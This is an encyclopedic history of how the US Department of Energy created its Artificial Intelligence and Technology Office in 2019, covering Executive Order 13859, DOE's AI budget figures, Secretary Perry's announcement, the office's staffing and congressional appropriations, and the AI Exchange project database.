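# The Founding of the US Department of Energy's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office in 2019

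## The Department of Energy and the 2019 executive order on AI

The Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) was a headquarters office of the US Department of Energy (DOE), responsible for coordinating the department's work on artificial intelligence (AI). Energy Secretary Rick Perry created it in September 2019. In *Secretary Perry Stands Up Office for Artificial Intelligence and Technology* (2019), the department tied the office to President Donald Trump's call for a national AI strategy. Trump had made that call a formal instruction to federal agencies in February 2019 with Executive Order 13859.

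### A department in several parts

Energy in the everyday sense is a small part of what DOE does. Its mission statement in the President's 2020 Budget, under *Department of Energy*, also includes scientific research, nuclear security and environmental clean-up. The administration requested $31.7 billion for DOE for fiscal year 2020. The Department of Energy's *FY 2020 Budget in Brief* (2019) lists $16.5 billion of that for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within DOE that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Another $6.5 billion is for cleaning up old nuclear sites, $5.5 billion is for science, and $2.4 billion is for the energy programs.

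The *Department of Energy Organization Act* (1977) put energy functions from many agencies under one Secretary to coordinate them, because the U.S. Congress had found responsibility for them too fragmented. The department is still a set of fairly separate organisations, divided among three under secretaries. In 2019 one oversaw the offices for fossil energy, nuclear energy, renewables, the electricity grid and cybersecurity. The Under Secretary for Science oversaw the Office of Science and the clean-up program, and the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security ran NNSA. The program offices at headquarters have their own budgets and pay for their own research, most of which happens at 17 national laboratories, nearly all run by contractors.

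NNSA, which accounts for half the department's budget, is more independent than the rest of the department. The Secretary may create, merge or close offices elsewhere as he sees fit (*42 U.S.C. § 7253*, 2019), but with narrow exceptions he may not do so inside NNSA (*50 U.S.C. § 2409*). He has authority over NNSA's head but can delegate it only to the Deputy Secretary. An office under the Under Secretary for Science, as AITO was at first, could therefore ask NNSA to cooperate but could not order it to.

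All of these parts did AI work. According to DOE's later AI strategy (Department of Energy, 2025), the department and its predecessors had sponsored mathematics and computer science that contributed to AI since the 1960s. In November 2019, Perry mentioned hundreds of AI projects in a speech that the Department of Energy published as *Secretary Perry Addresses the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The spending was hard to total. DOE's March budget summary gave one figure for its fiscal 2020 AI request, and six months later the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019), a yearly account of federal computing research, gave a different one.

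| DOE office | March 2019 count | September 2019 count |
|---|---|---|
| Science | $71 million | $119.5 million |
| NNSA | $48 million | no entry |
| Fossil Energy | no entry | $37.0 million |
| Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response | no entry | $5.1 million |
| Electricity | no entry | $0.8 million |
| Total | $119 million | $162.4 million |

The two figures for the Office of Science differ because the September count includes $48.5 million of AI-related work, mostly computing infrastructure, that the office records under other headings. NNSA is probably missing from the September count because that count covers non-defense spending. The similarity between $119 million and $119.5 million is a coincidence. Officials had defined AI differently, which is defensible, but a Secretary asking in 2019 how much the department was spending on AI would have received two different figures.

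If officials at headquarters could not easily tell what they were paying for, one laboratory might well build a tool that another already had. By law, the Under Secretary for Science, who in 2019 was Paul Dabbar, monitors the department's research programs and advises the Secretary of any "undesirable duplication or gaps". Perry seems to have thought the matter needed more than one official's attention, because besides creating AITO he asked his outside advisers how DOE could best apply AI to its missions and operations. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board (2020) dates its working group on the subject to October 2019, a month after AITO's founding.

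### Why supercomputers mattered

Training a machine-learning system can take a great deal of computation, and DOE owned some of the world's fastest computers. This gave it a place in AI policy before the executive order. In May 2018 the White House set up a Select Committee on AI, made up of senior research officials from across the government. Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) lists Dabbar among the members and reports that they discussed Summit, DOE's new supercomputer, at their first meeting that June. By the second meeting, in November, Summit and another DOE machine, Sierra, ranked as the two fastest in the world, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018).

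The Department of Energy was also planning larger machines. Its 2020 request included $809 million towards exascale computers, which can do a billion billion calculations a second, with $500 million for the Office of Science and $309 million for NNSA. The total was nearly seven times the $119 million for AI in the same document, so judged by its spending, DOE was more a builder of supercomputers than a developer of AI. After AITO was created, FedScoop's *DOE creates an AI office to capitalize on the technology’s ‘Golden Age’* linked the two, giving as the office's apparent rationale that AI development needs computing power and DOE has plenty.

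### What the order asked of DOE

Trump signed *Executive Order 13859*, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 11 February 2019. It set up the federal strategy known as the American AI Initiative. An executive order binds federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* counts this one among the AI measures of Trump's first term that carry the force of law. Some sections bind agencies more tightly than others, depending on the verbs they use.

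Section 2 contains six objectives:

- sustained investment in AI research and development
- better access to federal data, models and computing resources
- fewer barriers to the use of AI
- technical standards that reduce vulnerability to attack
- training for researchers and workers
- a plan to protect the American advantage from rival countries

The first objective concerned DOE directly because the department funded research. Its laboratories and computers made it unusually well placed to meet the second. But the six objectives applied only to "implementing agencies", and Trump let the Select Committee's co-chairs choose those agencies.

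Section 3 of the order makes the committee responsible for coordinating the Initiative and has its co-chairs decide which agencies must carry it out. Under the committee's charter from the National Science and Technology Council, the three co-chairs come from the White House science office, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Dabbar, as DOE's Under Secretary for Science, sat on the committee as an ordinary member and was not one of the three who chose the agencies. The order does not list these agencies, but there is little doubt that DOE was one. It fits the order's description because it conducts AI research and develops applications, and its AI spending appears in the first report under the order's rules.

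Section 4 required the heads of implementing agencies that perform or fund research to "consider AI as an agency R&D priority" and budget an appropriate amount for it. They had to send their plans to the White House budget and science offices every year. Within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, they had to name the programs concerned and estimate the spending on each. The September 2019 count in the table was the first result of this reporting. The National Science and Technology Council put the government's total non-defense AI request for 2020 at $973.5 million. DOE's share was about a sixth, smaller than those of the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health.

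The order does not explain the growth in DOE's AI budget. In the narrower category of programs that are primarily AI, DOE outside NNSA spent $37.6 million in fiscal 2018, expected to spend $72.5 million in 2019 and requested $108.0 million for 2020. Trump signed the order more than four months into fiscal 2019, and DOE published its 2020 request within weeks, too soon for the order to have shaped it much.

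The first half of the next section, 5(a), applies more broadly, to all agencies. Their heads had to review federal data and models for anything that outside AI researchers could use. They also had to improve the inventories that help people find such data, and then work on access and quality based on researchers' feedback. The Office of Management and Budget had 90 days to ask the public which data they wanted, and did so in July 2019, about two months late. Agencies had 180 days to consider how to improve the datasets that researchers cared about most. They also had to identify obstacles to release, including privacy, safety and security, the last of which is a real concern for the Department of Energy because it holds nuclear weapons data.

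Only section 5(b) mentions the Secretary of Energy by title. It says that he, the Secretaries of Defense, Commerce, and Health and Human Services, and the heads of NASA and the National Science Foundation "shall, to the extent appropriate and consistent with applicable law," give AI priority when they allocate high-performance computing. They could assign AI projects more discretionary machine time, draw on reserves, or use "any other appropriate mechanisms". The section sets no quota or deadline. *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's report on the first year, gives as its example of this instruction in practice DOE's opening of its supercomputers to a partnership with the National Cancer Institute to develop AI for cancer research.

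The order provided no new money. Section 10(b) makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the Associated Press (2019) reported on the day of the signing that the administration considered funding to be up to Congress. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained in Route Fifty's *Trump launches AI leadership plan* that a transformative initiative would take more than reprogrammed funds. DOE therefore had to fund anything new, including an office, from existing money or wait for a later budget.

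### Whether the order required an office

On the day of the signing, DOE reposted *President Donald J. Trump Is Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a summary of the order that the White House had issued, with statements from Perry and Dabbar underneath. Perry treated the order as mainly about computers. He said the President had given DOE "a mandate to further utilize our world class computing infrastructure" and so to speed up existing AI research. He pointed out that DOE had five of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, and he named oil and gas exploration, grid management and precision medicine among the uses for AI. The instruction on computing was the only one addressed to the Secretary of Energy by title, though "mandate" is a strong word for an instruction that applies "to the extent appropriate".

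Dabbar spoke in general terms, saying that DOE and its predecessors had led in advanced computing since the Manhattan Project and that AI would be critical to the country's challenges. Neither he nor Perry mentioned a new office. Perry referred to "DOE's Artificial Intelligence program", although the budget does not show a single AI program.

The order does not mention a new office or tell agencies to put a particular official in charge of AI. The closest wording is in section 4(a), which tells the heads of research agencies to "consider appropriate administrative actions to increase focus on AI for 2019". Creating AITO in September 2019 fits that wording, but a memo to the laboratories would have fitted too, and the section only required agency heads to consider such actions.

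Perry did not need the order to create the office, because the US Code already let him establish offices outside NNSA. Section 10(a) of the order left the legal powers of department heads unchanged. The Defense Department was forming its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center by June 2018, as ExecutiveGov reported, eight months before Trump signed the order. Commerce, Health and Human Services, NASA and the National Science Foundation received the same supercomputing instruction as DOE. But in a list of federal agencies' AI roles that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a year later, only the Defense and Energy entries mentioned a new AI office or center. This is consistent with offices being optional, though it is weak evidence because the list is selective.

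A better argument for linking AITO to the executive order is practical. Somebody at DOE had to compile the yearly list of AI programs, find out which data the laboratories could share, and see that AI projects got their machine time. That required knowing what several program offices and 17 laboratories were doing, and a Secretary could reasonably decide that the work called for a permanent staff. On this argument, AITO was a sensible way to comply with the order, but creating it was Perry's choice. Officials also described it as his decision. In his November speech, Perry said that the Initiative "calls on every federal agency" to help and that DOE had "answered the call", but he said of AITO itself, "I established" it. In the Department of Energy's *What They Are Saying* (2019), Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, commended "the Secretary for establishing" the office.

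The order's text can establish what Perry had to do, by what date and with whose money, but not why he created the office. The wording is equally consistent with Perry concluding from the order that he needed an office and with his already wanting one and finding a good reason for it in the order. The idea may also have come up in the Select Committee, whose charter covers "structures" for planning and coordinating AI research, but an executive order would not record that discussion. Perry's February statement is slight evidence against a plan that was ready from the start, because he talked about supercomputers rather than announcing an AI office, even though the launch of a national AI strategy was the obvious occasion to do so.

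## What the department announced in September 2019

### From May to August

Perry returned to AI on 7 May 2019 with an opinion article for the business news channel CNBC, arguing that it was time for America to boost its dominance in the field. The Department of Energy linked to the article in *Secretary Perry Applauds President Trump’s Action on A.I., Announces XLab Summit* (2019), a 21 June release that welcomed an updated White House plan for AI research. In the release, Perry also announced an AI summit in Chicago that October, where laboratory scientists would show companies what DOE's supercomputers could do. Neither he nor Dabbar, who added a statement, mentioned an AI office.

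Meanwhile, the Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley laboratories held four "AI for Science" town halls between July and October, the last in Washington. *AI for Science* (Stevens, Nichols and Yelick, 2023) puts the attendance at more than 1,000 scientists and engineers. ASCAC (2020), a committee that advises DOE on scientific computing, puts it at over 1,300, including people from all 17 laboratories, 39 companies and more than 90 universities. Participants discussed what AI could do for science over the next decade, such as suggesting millions of candidate materials or picking out rare events in data that arrive too fast to store. The laboratories organised the meetings without an AI office at headquarters to lead them. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AITO was indispensable, because a series of meetings is much easier to organise than a lasting record of who is working on what.

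Perry also sought outside advice on AI. In November, he said he had directed the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board "earlier this year" to form a working group on the subject. The board's *Preliminary Findings* (2020) includes his request, which asked the members to look at DOE's opportunities in AI, its research and workforce needs, possible partnerships, and how its plans related to those of other agencies. He also asked whether, and how far, the federal government should lead the development of the next generation of AI. He did not ask whether DOE needed a new office. One of the two co-chairs, Caltech president Thomas Rosenbaum, joined the board only in late September, when the department named him in *Secretary Perry Announces Members of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board* (2019). The group delivered its first findings in March 2020, too late to have influenced Perry's decision to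 set up AITO.

### The announcement

On 5 September the department invited reporters to a public conversation the following afternoon between Perry and Kratsios, the chief technology officer. Dr. Patrick Soon-Shiong would moderate it at the Breakthroughs in Medicine summit in Rancho Palos Verdes, California (Department of Energy, 2019). The department said the two would discuss the administration's AI strategy and DOE's efforts, but did not say they would announce an office.

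The medical summit was relevant to DOE's work, which already included using its supercomputers for cancer research. In August, DOE had also announced in *Secretary Perry to Sign MOU With The Weill Family Foundation* (2019) that Perry would sign an agreement with the foundation and host a discussion of AI at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The foundation's chairman, Sandy Weill, later said the partnership would use AI against neurological diseases, including traumatic brain injury.

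Perry announced AITO at the summit on Friday 6 September, and the department issued a release the same day. The Department of Energy's *Cheryl Ingstad Sworn in as Director of DOE’s Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* (2020), published five months later, dates the office's creation to 5 September. Both dates can be right if Perry approved the office on the Thursday and made it public on the Friday. A departmental text in the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's findings also dates the announcement to the 5th, but this is probably a mistake, because its footnote cites the release of the 6th.

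On stage Perry predicted that the office would "transform a lot of different areas in this country". Much of the rest of his speech, as reported in Nextgov's *Energy Unveils Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office*, was about supercomputing. He said that the United States had ranked third in the world when he arrived, behind China and Switzerland, and that the administration had since raised funding for supercomputing capacity by 45% and the country again had the fastest machine. These gains came from buying hardware, and AITO had no part in them. Kratsios came closer to explaining why a department might want a coordinating office when he said that AI "cuts across everything that agencies do" and does not sit in a silo.

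### The vision and the mission

In the release, the Department of Energy called AITO the "coordinating hub" for its AI work. Perry said the office would "concentrate our existing efforts" and help American AI researchers get access to federal data, models and high-performance computing. The promise of access follows the second objective of Executive Order 13859 almost word for word and is the clearest sign of the order's influence in the announcement.

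The department reworded the vision and mission on the office's website during 2020. The older vision still appeared in the advisory board's March 2020 findings. The newer one is from the Department of Energy's *About the Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, a copy of the site archived in December 2020.

| Part of the statement | September 2019 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision for DOE | a "world-leading AI enterprise" | the government's lead agency in the civilian use of AI |
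| Delivery | faster delivery of AI-enabled capabilities | no change |
| Scale | department-wide development and impact of AI | department-wide development of AI |
| Synchronisation | AI activities | AI applications |
| Partnerships | more partnerships | more strategic partnerships with the public and private sectors |

An AI-enabled capability is a working tool that uses AI. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, was developing software to help grid operators respond to emergencies. Delivering it faster would mean getting it from the laboratory to those operators sooner. AITO could find these users and help remove obstacles such as restrictions on data, while the laboratory's scientists wrote the software.

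Scaling up AI would mean more programs using it for work that matters to the department. This is hard to do through coordination alone. A coordinating office can share tools and good examples, but new projects need money, and the program offices controlled the research budgets.

Synchronising activities is the aim that best fits a coordinating hub. It would mean knowing what each program and laboratory was doing, so that one team could reuse another's work. The advisory board's working group observed that many AI projects at DOE seemed to start from a "blank sheet of paper", and that project managers had trouble learning from earlier efforts. AITO's remedy was a database called the AI Exchange (AIX), which by March 2020 held summaries of more than 300 projects. Such a catalogue helps scientists find out whom to contact, but it does not give the office power to stop a project that duplicates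 another.

Perry later listed other parts of government, companies, universities and allied countries as partners. AITO could introduce a company to the right laboratory and help them agree on terms. The department could already do this, as the Weill agreement shows, so in this area the office would be adding effort to existing work.

None of these aims involves funding or conducting research, but the department was not always careful about the difference. Its 2019 vision of DOE "accelerating the research, development, delivery, and adoption of AI" could describe a research agency. By February 2020 the department was calling AITO the central body responsible for the "development, coordination and application" of AI, and someone who read only that description would reasonably expect the office to build AI systems. MeriTalk's September 2019 list of the mission, however, omits the access to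 data and computers that Perry had promised in the release.

The later vision is narrower because the word "civilian" leaves out military uses, although half of DOE's budget went to NNSA and Perry had said that AITO would help with nuclear security. DOE may have chosen the word simply to keep clear of the Defense Department, which had its own AI center. The later vision is also more ambitious. Any department can try to become a world-leading AI enterprise by improving its own work, but a lead agency has to be ahead of other agencies and have them accept its lead, which AITO could not bring about from inside one department.

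### Perry's reasons

In September Perry gave only a general reason for the office, saying that the world was in a "Golden Age of AI" and that DOE's science and computing would be critical to "securing America's dominance". He was more specific two months later before the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and defense.

In that speech, which the Department of Energy (DOE) published as prepared, Perry began with the Manhattan Project. He argued that the results would have been catastrophic if America's enemies had built the atomic bomb first, and that the country now faced a similar moment with AI. He said China and Russia were "striving to overtake us" and undermining the security of others, and that China was building an AI surveillance state. He asked what the two countries would do if they won. DOE, he said, had the computers and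 expertise to help America win, and he had established AITO to turn the department into a world-leading AI enterprise. He expected AI, exascale computing and quantum technology to form a "technology triad", modeled on the nuclear triad of land, sea and air.

He made the connection explicit in a message for a Department of Energy (2019) newsletter sent on 19 November, shortly before he left office. After describing the race, he wrote, "That is why I established the Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office." He called it one of his proudest achievements. This is his most direct statement of motive, but it came two months after the event and is not independent of the speech, which much of the message repeats nearly word for word. The talk of "dominance" in May and September suggests that he was thinking about rivalry from early on, even if the warnings about China and Russia particularly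 suited a national security audience.

The race alone doesn't explain why DOE needed this particular office. The Manhattan Project was an enormous program that built things, so comparing AI to it is a better argument for spending more on AI than for coordinating what DOE already had. Perry also needed to argue that poor coordination was holding the department back, but he hardly mentioned it. AITO used both arguments in its material for the advisory board. It listed reducing "duplicative efforts" as one purpose of the AIX database and warned that China was outspending the United States on AI research.

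Dabbar introduced AITO in the Department of Energy's *AI@DOE* newsletter. He said it would apply the department's computers, facilities and "team science" to speed up discovery in energy, materials, health care and transportation, and did not mention a foreign rival. Deputy Secretary Dan Brouillette, in an October newsletter from the Department of Energy (2019), thought the biggest change might come if the government used AI to cut its own redundancy and waste.

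### The reactions DOE published

On 13 September the Department of Energy published what it called a sampling of reactions to the office, all of them favorable. They came from Kratsios, five members of Congress, 13 laboratory directors, three managers of nuclear weapons sites, contractors at those sites, and companies including Microsoft, Dell and the chip maker Cerebras. DOE chose the statements, so they don't measure opinion about AITO. Many of the people quoted also had reason to be polite, because DOE paid for the laboratories and the weapons sites.

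Four of the members of Congress were Republicans: Senator Jim Risch and Representatives Lee Zeldin, Pete Olson and Chuck Fleischmann. The fifth, Representative Bill Foster, was a Democrat whose Illinois district included Argonne. Risch, Zeldin and Fleischmann also had a national laboratory in their state or district, and Olson was co-chair of the House AI caucus. Support from both parties fits Kratsios's remark at the summit that AI was "extraordinarily non-partisan", but local interest would explain most of it equally well.

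The statements are mainly useful as evidence of what people thought the office was. Most of the laboratory directors wrote chiefly about their own AI projects and said they looked forward to working with AITO. The few who were specific expected coordination. Brookhaven's director, Doon Gibbs, thought the office would help "coordinate and leverage" AI work across the department, and the manager of the Kansas City weapons plant hoped people would share more information. Nobody mentioned a budget. Fleischmann called AITO a "facility", which suggests he did not clearly understand what it was.

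FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, quoted the office's vision and wrote that "there are few details about the office available beyond that". DOE's selection of press coverage included extracts from Fortune, Nextgov, ExecutiveGov and MeriTalk, which mostly repeated the announcement, but nothing from FedScoop.

### The Chicago summit

In September, Perry and Dabbar presented the new office to Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft. The office made its first large public appearance at the AI summit at the Drake Hotel in Chicago on 2 and 3 October. The summit was the fourth in the InnovationXLab series, which Perry had designed to bring companies together with the national laboratories. The department said in *Secretary Perry and DOE Leadership to Host Fourth Innovation XLab Summit* (2019) that the event would highlight the "recently premiered" AITO. However, Perry had announced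 the summit in June, and it would have taken place without AITO.

Nearly 400 people came, according to the Department of Energy's *InnovationXLab* (2019), and 16 of the 17 laboratories showed their work. Argonne and DOE's Office of Technology Transitions, which helps companies use laboratory inventions, organised the program. AITO's staff attended alongside that office as representatives of headquarters, and Perry visited them. The advisory board also met in Chicago on the first afternoon, and the public notice from the Department of Energy (2019) listed AI on the agenda.

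The money announced at the summit came from parts of the department other than AITO. A release from the Department of Energy (2019) has the heading "$50 million in new funding for AI research", though the two items under it add up to $48 million. Up to $35 million was from ARPA-E, DOE's agency for high-risk energy research, for tools to make nuclear plants cheaper to run. The other $13 million was from the Office of Science, for five projects on AI as a scientific tool. The Office of Technology Transitions contributed a website where investors could look up AI experts at the laboratories. The release mentions AITO only in its last line, which gives the office's web page for more information.

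The hosts made the most useful remarks about partnerships, one of the office's aims. Ushma Kriplani, who managed partnerships at Argonne National Laboratory, said that companies already had many of the capabilities in AI, unlike in batteries or advanced manufacturing. Ideas would have to flow in both directions, she said, and it took time to find questions that interested both sides equally. Her colleague Rick Stevens, one of the town hall chairs, called the summit "still a first step". He thought that a national AI strategy would help turn the conversations into partnerships, and that government, universities and companies would need to write it together. DOE had presented AITO a month earlier as part of the President's call for such a strategy, but Stevens evidently regarded the strategy as unfinished.

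## Where the office sat, who staffed it and what it cost

### Under the Under Secretary for Science

Paul Dabbar, the Under Secretary for Science, wrote in the Department of Energy's September 2019 newsletter that AITO reported directly to him. He also oversaw the Office of Science, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the AI money DOE was requesting outside NNSA. If AITO found two Office of Science programs paying for the same tool, it could take the matter to Dabbar. He was also legally required to watch for duplicated research, so a staff that tracked AI projects was useful to him.

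The rest belonged to the fossil energy, electricity and cybersecurity offices. Those offices reported to Mark Menezes, the Under Secretary of Energy, so if one declined to work with AITO, Dabbar had to persuade Menezes or go to the Secretary.

AITO had even less influence over NNSA. In its fiscal 2020 spending agreement, the U.S. Congress (2019) barred DOE from spending money even to study combining NNSA's functions with the rest of the department. NNSA could still choose to share information with AITO, but it had little need for the office because the same agreement allowed it up to $48 million for AI through its own computing program.

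A Department of Energy table of funding by organization for the 2021 request listed AITO's 2020 money under "Direct Reports", next to the general counsel and the chief information officer, and not under Dabbar. The account that paid for AITO doesn't explain this, because the Office of Technology Transitions drew on the same account and was listed under Dabbar. The department's budget staff may not have assigned the new office to anyone yet. Dabbar swore in AITO's director in February 2020, so he was probably still in charge of the office then.

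### Dimitri Kusnezov

Dimitri Kusnezov became DOE's Deputy Under Secretary for Artificial Intelligence and Technology in February 2019, before the department had an AI office and in the same month that Trump signed the executive order. He was a theoretical physicist who had taught at Yale and joined NNSA in late 2001, according to the Department of Energy's *Dimitri Kusnezov*. Like the department, he came to AI from supercomputing. Penn State's *Brief Biographical Summary* says he led NNSA's supercomputing program, which built the first machine capable of a million billion calculations a second.

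*Dimitri Kusnezov*, a later profile from Japan's science and technology agency (JST), credits Kusnezov with leading DOE's work on AI, "including creating a new AI Office". The profile is a curriculum vitae, and he or his staff probably supplied the text, so it isn't independent evidence. The claim is still plausible, since AI was his whole job. It is also compatible with Perry's "I established", because a Secretary can approve an office that somebody else designed. Kusnezov's appointment makes it a little more likely that officials were considering managing AI centrally well before September, although Perry did not mention an office in February.

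Kusnezov's formal relation to AITO is unclear. Dabbar's word "directly" suggests that nobody stood between him and the office. The Penn State summary describes Kusnezov's job as advancing AI across all of DOE's "mission, operational and business functions", which is almost the same as AITO's remit, but does not mention any authority over AITO. He may have been mainly an adviser and spokesman, since he spoke for DOE at a Politico summit on AI on 17 September, eleven days after Perry announced the office. He may equally have supervised the office's daily work on Dabbar's behalf.

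### From nine detailees to a director

An unnamed source told FedScoop that the office opened with nine detailees from around the department and expected to add staff as resources became available. Detailees are federal employees lent temporarily to another office while keeping their original posts. Borrowing staff let Perry open AITO at once, without a budget line or months of hiring. The detailees already knew the department, but their home offices could want them back. By February 2020 the staff had reached double digits.

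Dabbar swore in AITO's first director, Cheryl Ingstad, on 4 February, five months after the founding. Perry had left by then, and his former deputy, Dan Brouillette, was Secretary. Ingstad came from the manufacturer 3M, where, according to the Department of Energy, she had led efforts to turn machine learning research into commercial products. Before that she had been an early leader in the information operations branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. Her degrees were in international economics and relations rather than computer science. Her commercial experience was arguably more useful than a research background would have been, because the office was supposed to get AI out of the laboratory faster.

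In *A Message From Leadership*, Ingstad (2020) thanked Brouillette and Dabbar for trusting her to "lay the foundation" of the office. The office was already five months old, but the phrase is fair if its staff until then had mostly been on loan. She quoted Brouillette on a "race for AI supremacy", which had been Perry's main argument for the office before he left. But she emphasized partnerships with other agencies, companies, universities and allies, because DOE "cannot do it alone".

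Her first task was to review more than 600 AI projects across the department. In March 2020, the AI Exchange covered a little over 300. The two figures may count different things, but if they are comparable, AITO had written up only about half of the work it was supposed to coordinate. Starting with a review suggests that headquarters was still finding out what AI work DOE was doing six months after Perry promised to concentrate it.

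Ingstad argued that AITO could do more than its small budget suggested, because it would work through the funds of other offices. The argument has some merit. If a few people can persuade a program office to adapt an existing tool instead of paying for a new one, the saving may be larger than their salaries. But AITO would keep its influence only as long as program managers found its advice useful.

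### The first appropriation

Perry founded AITO in the last month of fiscal 2019, six months after the administration had sent Congress its budget for 2020, which requested no money for the office. Congress still gave AITO $2.5 million in the December 2019 spending agreement, on a new line with blanks in the columns for the previous year and the request. The office therefore had no appropriation of its own for its first three months, which is probably the simplest explanation for the detailees.

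Congress put AITO's $2.5 million for 2020 inside Departmental Administration, a $161 million account that pays for headquarters functions such as lawyers and accountants. The summary table at the front of the Department of Energy's *FY 2021 Congressional Budget Request* (2020) shows zero for AITO in 2020 because it lists only accounts, and the department proposed a separate account for AITO only from 2021. The 2020 funding appears in a footnote nearly 300 pages later. The Office of International Affairs, for which DOE proposed the same change, also has a zero for 2020, although it received $26.8 million.

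The AITO chapter of the request gives the full breakdown:

| Item | 2020, enacted | 2021, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $2,000,000 | $2,412,000 |
| Travel | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Support services | $200,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Other related expenses | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Total | $2,500,000 | $4,912,000 |
| Full-time equivalents (FTEs) | 7 | 12 |

The 7 FTEs for 2020 are consistent with the nine detailees of September 2019, because an FTE measures the work of one person employed full time for a year, not headcount. Nine people who each worked full time for nine months, for example, would come to 6.75 FTEs. A detailee may also still be counted by the home office, in which case the nine could have worked at AITO without adding to its FTEs.

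The salary figures, which work out to about $286,000 per FTE in 2020 and $201,000 in 2021, are harder to explain. Even with benefits, the first is a lot for a civil servant. AITO may have used part of the $2 million to reimburse the offices that lent it staff, or the new posts for 2021 may have been more junior. The 2020 split may also have been only a rough plan, since Congress had settled the total a few weeks before and every figure in that column is a multiple of $100,000.

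### What the department wanted for 2021

In February 2020, the administration asked Congress to almost double AITO's budget, to $4.9 million. Salaries accounted for only $412,000 of the increase. The request included $1.1 million for support services, meaning contractors and consultants working under the federal staff. They were to help coordinate data and places for testing AI across the laboratories, run workshops on what DOE most needed from AI, and work on "co-design of AI memory and hardware technologies", meaning developing chips and software together. The money for other expenses covered rent, computers, software licences, security checks and AI courses for DOE employees.

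The Department of Energy proposed wording for the law that would have given AITO the full $4,912,000 "for program direction", the budget category that pays for an office's staff, travel, contractors and overheads. The office therefore had no research grants to award.

The White House described the request more loosely. The President's 2021 Budget says the $5 million for AITO (the same sum, rounded) is "to enhance important AI R&D projects already underway", which a reader could easily take to mean research funding. In DOE's own chapter, only a mention of "new program pilots" supports that reading, and the department did not set aside a sum for them.

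DOE sought about $259 million for AI as a whole in fiscal 2021, so AITO's request was about 1.9% of the total. The Office of Science was to get $125 million for AI and machine learning, up from $71 million in the previous year's request. A coordinating office doesn't need to be large, and 1.9% would be a reasonable price for preventing even a modest amount of wasted work. If AITO had improved the use of a tenth of the $259 million, it would have affected more than five times its own budget.

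While AITO was to grow, the administration proposed to cut the Office of Science as a whole by 17%, to $5.8 billion, and to abolish ARPA-E. ARPA-E was one of the main funders AITO was supposed to coordinate, and had supplied up to $35 million of the AI funding announced in Chicago four months earlier. DOE listed support for the President's executive order on AI as its first reason for funding AITO. Officials could have believed in this reason and also known that citing it was a good way to protect a new office in a year of cuts.

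### Oversight and the AI Exchange

In the request, DOE called AITO its lead for "coordinating and overseeing" work on AI, which was stronger wording than the "coordinating hub" of September. AITO was to write DOE's AI strategy, evaluate the scope and effectiveness of its AI programs, look for gaps among them, and check that projects fitted the government's national plan for AI research. Program offices and laboratories would "engage AITO in oversight of funded AI projects for transparency and shared learning".

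The last phrase limits the role considerably. DOE did not propose giving AITO an overseer's usual powers to approve a project, delay it or cut off its money, and other offices had already funded the projects it would oversee. In practice, oversight meant that program managers would tell AITO what they were doing and AITO would tell others. The department did not say what would happen to a manager who did not report. Twelve people could hardly have judged the effectiveness of 600 projects in any depth, because each would have had 50 projects to review on top of the workshops, partnerships and training.

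The AI Exchange was the main tool for this work. In the request, DOE said it was meant to spread the benefits of AI across the department, "to replicate successful AI solutions and to eliminate duplication of efforts". Replication is easier than eliminating duplication. If a laboratory has trained a system to predict when a pump will fail, a team elsewhere can find the entry, call the scientists and adapt the method to its own equipment. Both have a reason to take part, since the team saves time and the laboratory gains a user.

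Eliminating duplication takes more work, because somebody has to compare the entries, notice that two teams are solving the same problem and persuade one of them to stop or join the other. Similar projects can also be worth keeping, since scientists often learn from attacking a problem in different ways. The database could become less useful if laboratories came to see it as a way to find projects to cut, because teams that feared losing their funding would have a reason to describe their work vaguely or leave it out.

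AITO planned to "institutionalize" the AIX in 2021, which presumably meant turning it from a one-time collection into a database that people routinely updated and consulted. DOE gave it no budget line and did not require laboratories to contribute, so its quality would depend on goodwill and the persistence of AITO's staff.

### What Congress enacted for 2021

In its final agreement for fiscal 2021, Congress refused to give AITO a separate account and kept it in Departmental Administration at $2.5 million, the same as in 2020 and about half of the request. The refusal of the account was probably not aimed at AITO, because Congress treated International Affairs the same way.

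The conditions on the money, however, were specific to AITO. Congress provided the $2.5 million "for personnel expenses" related to coordination and stated that it was not funding anything programmatic. Read literally, "personnel expenses" is narrower than program direction and would leave little room for the $1.3 million that DOE had wanted for contractors. Congress also told the department to keep running its AI programs through "the appropriate program offices". DOE had already described this division of labour, but it was now an instruction, and it prevented AITO from growing into a research funder through its pilots.

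In the same agreement, Congress gave the Office of Science at least $100 million for AI and machine learning, which was 40 times AITO's budget but less than the administration had requested. The agreement also included up to $40 million for the Office of Science's computing program to develop computer memory suited to AI. AITO had hoped to do some work on AI memory through its contractors.

Congress directed the Secretary, rather than AITO or the Under Secretary for Science, to lead the coordination of AI across the program offices. This was sensible because, of the three, only the Secretary had authority over Dabbar's offices, Menezes's offices and the head of NNSA. It may also have been simply conventional, since Congress addresses most of its instructions to the Secretary or the department.

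## What auditors and later reorganisations show

### What the office produced

In August 2020, AITO launched the First Five Consortium, a partnership to develop AI tools for first responders. The office later consulted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards, and wrote the AI Risk Management Playbook, a guide to the ways AI systems can go wrong and what to do about them. Such work suited a small office because nobody had to give up a project or a budget for it.

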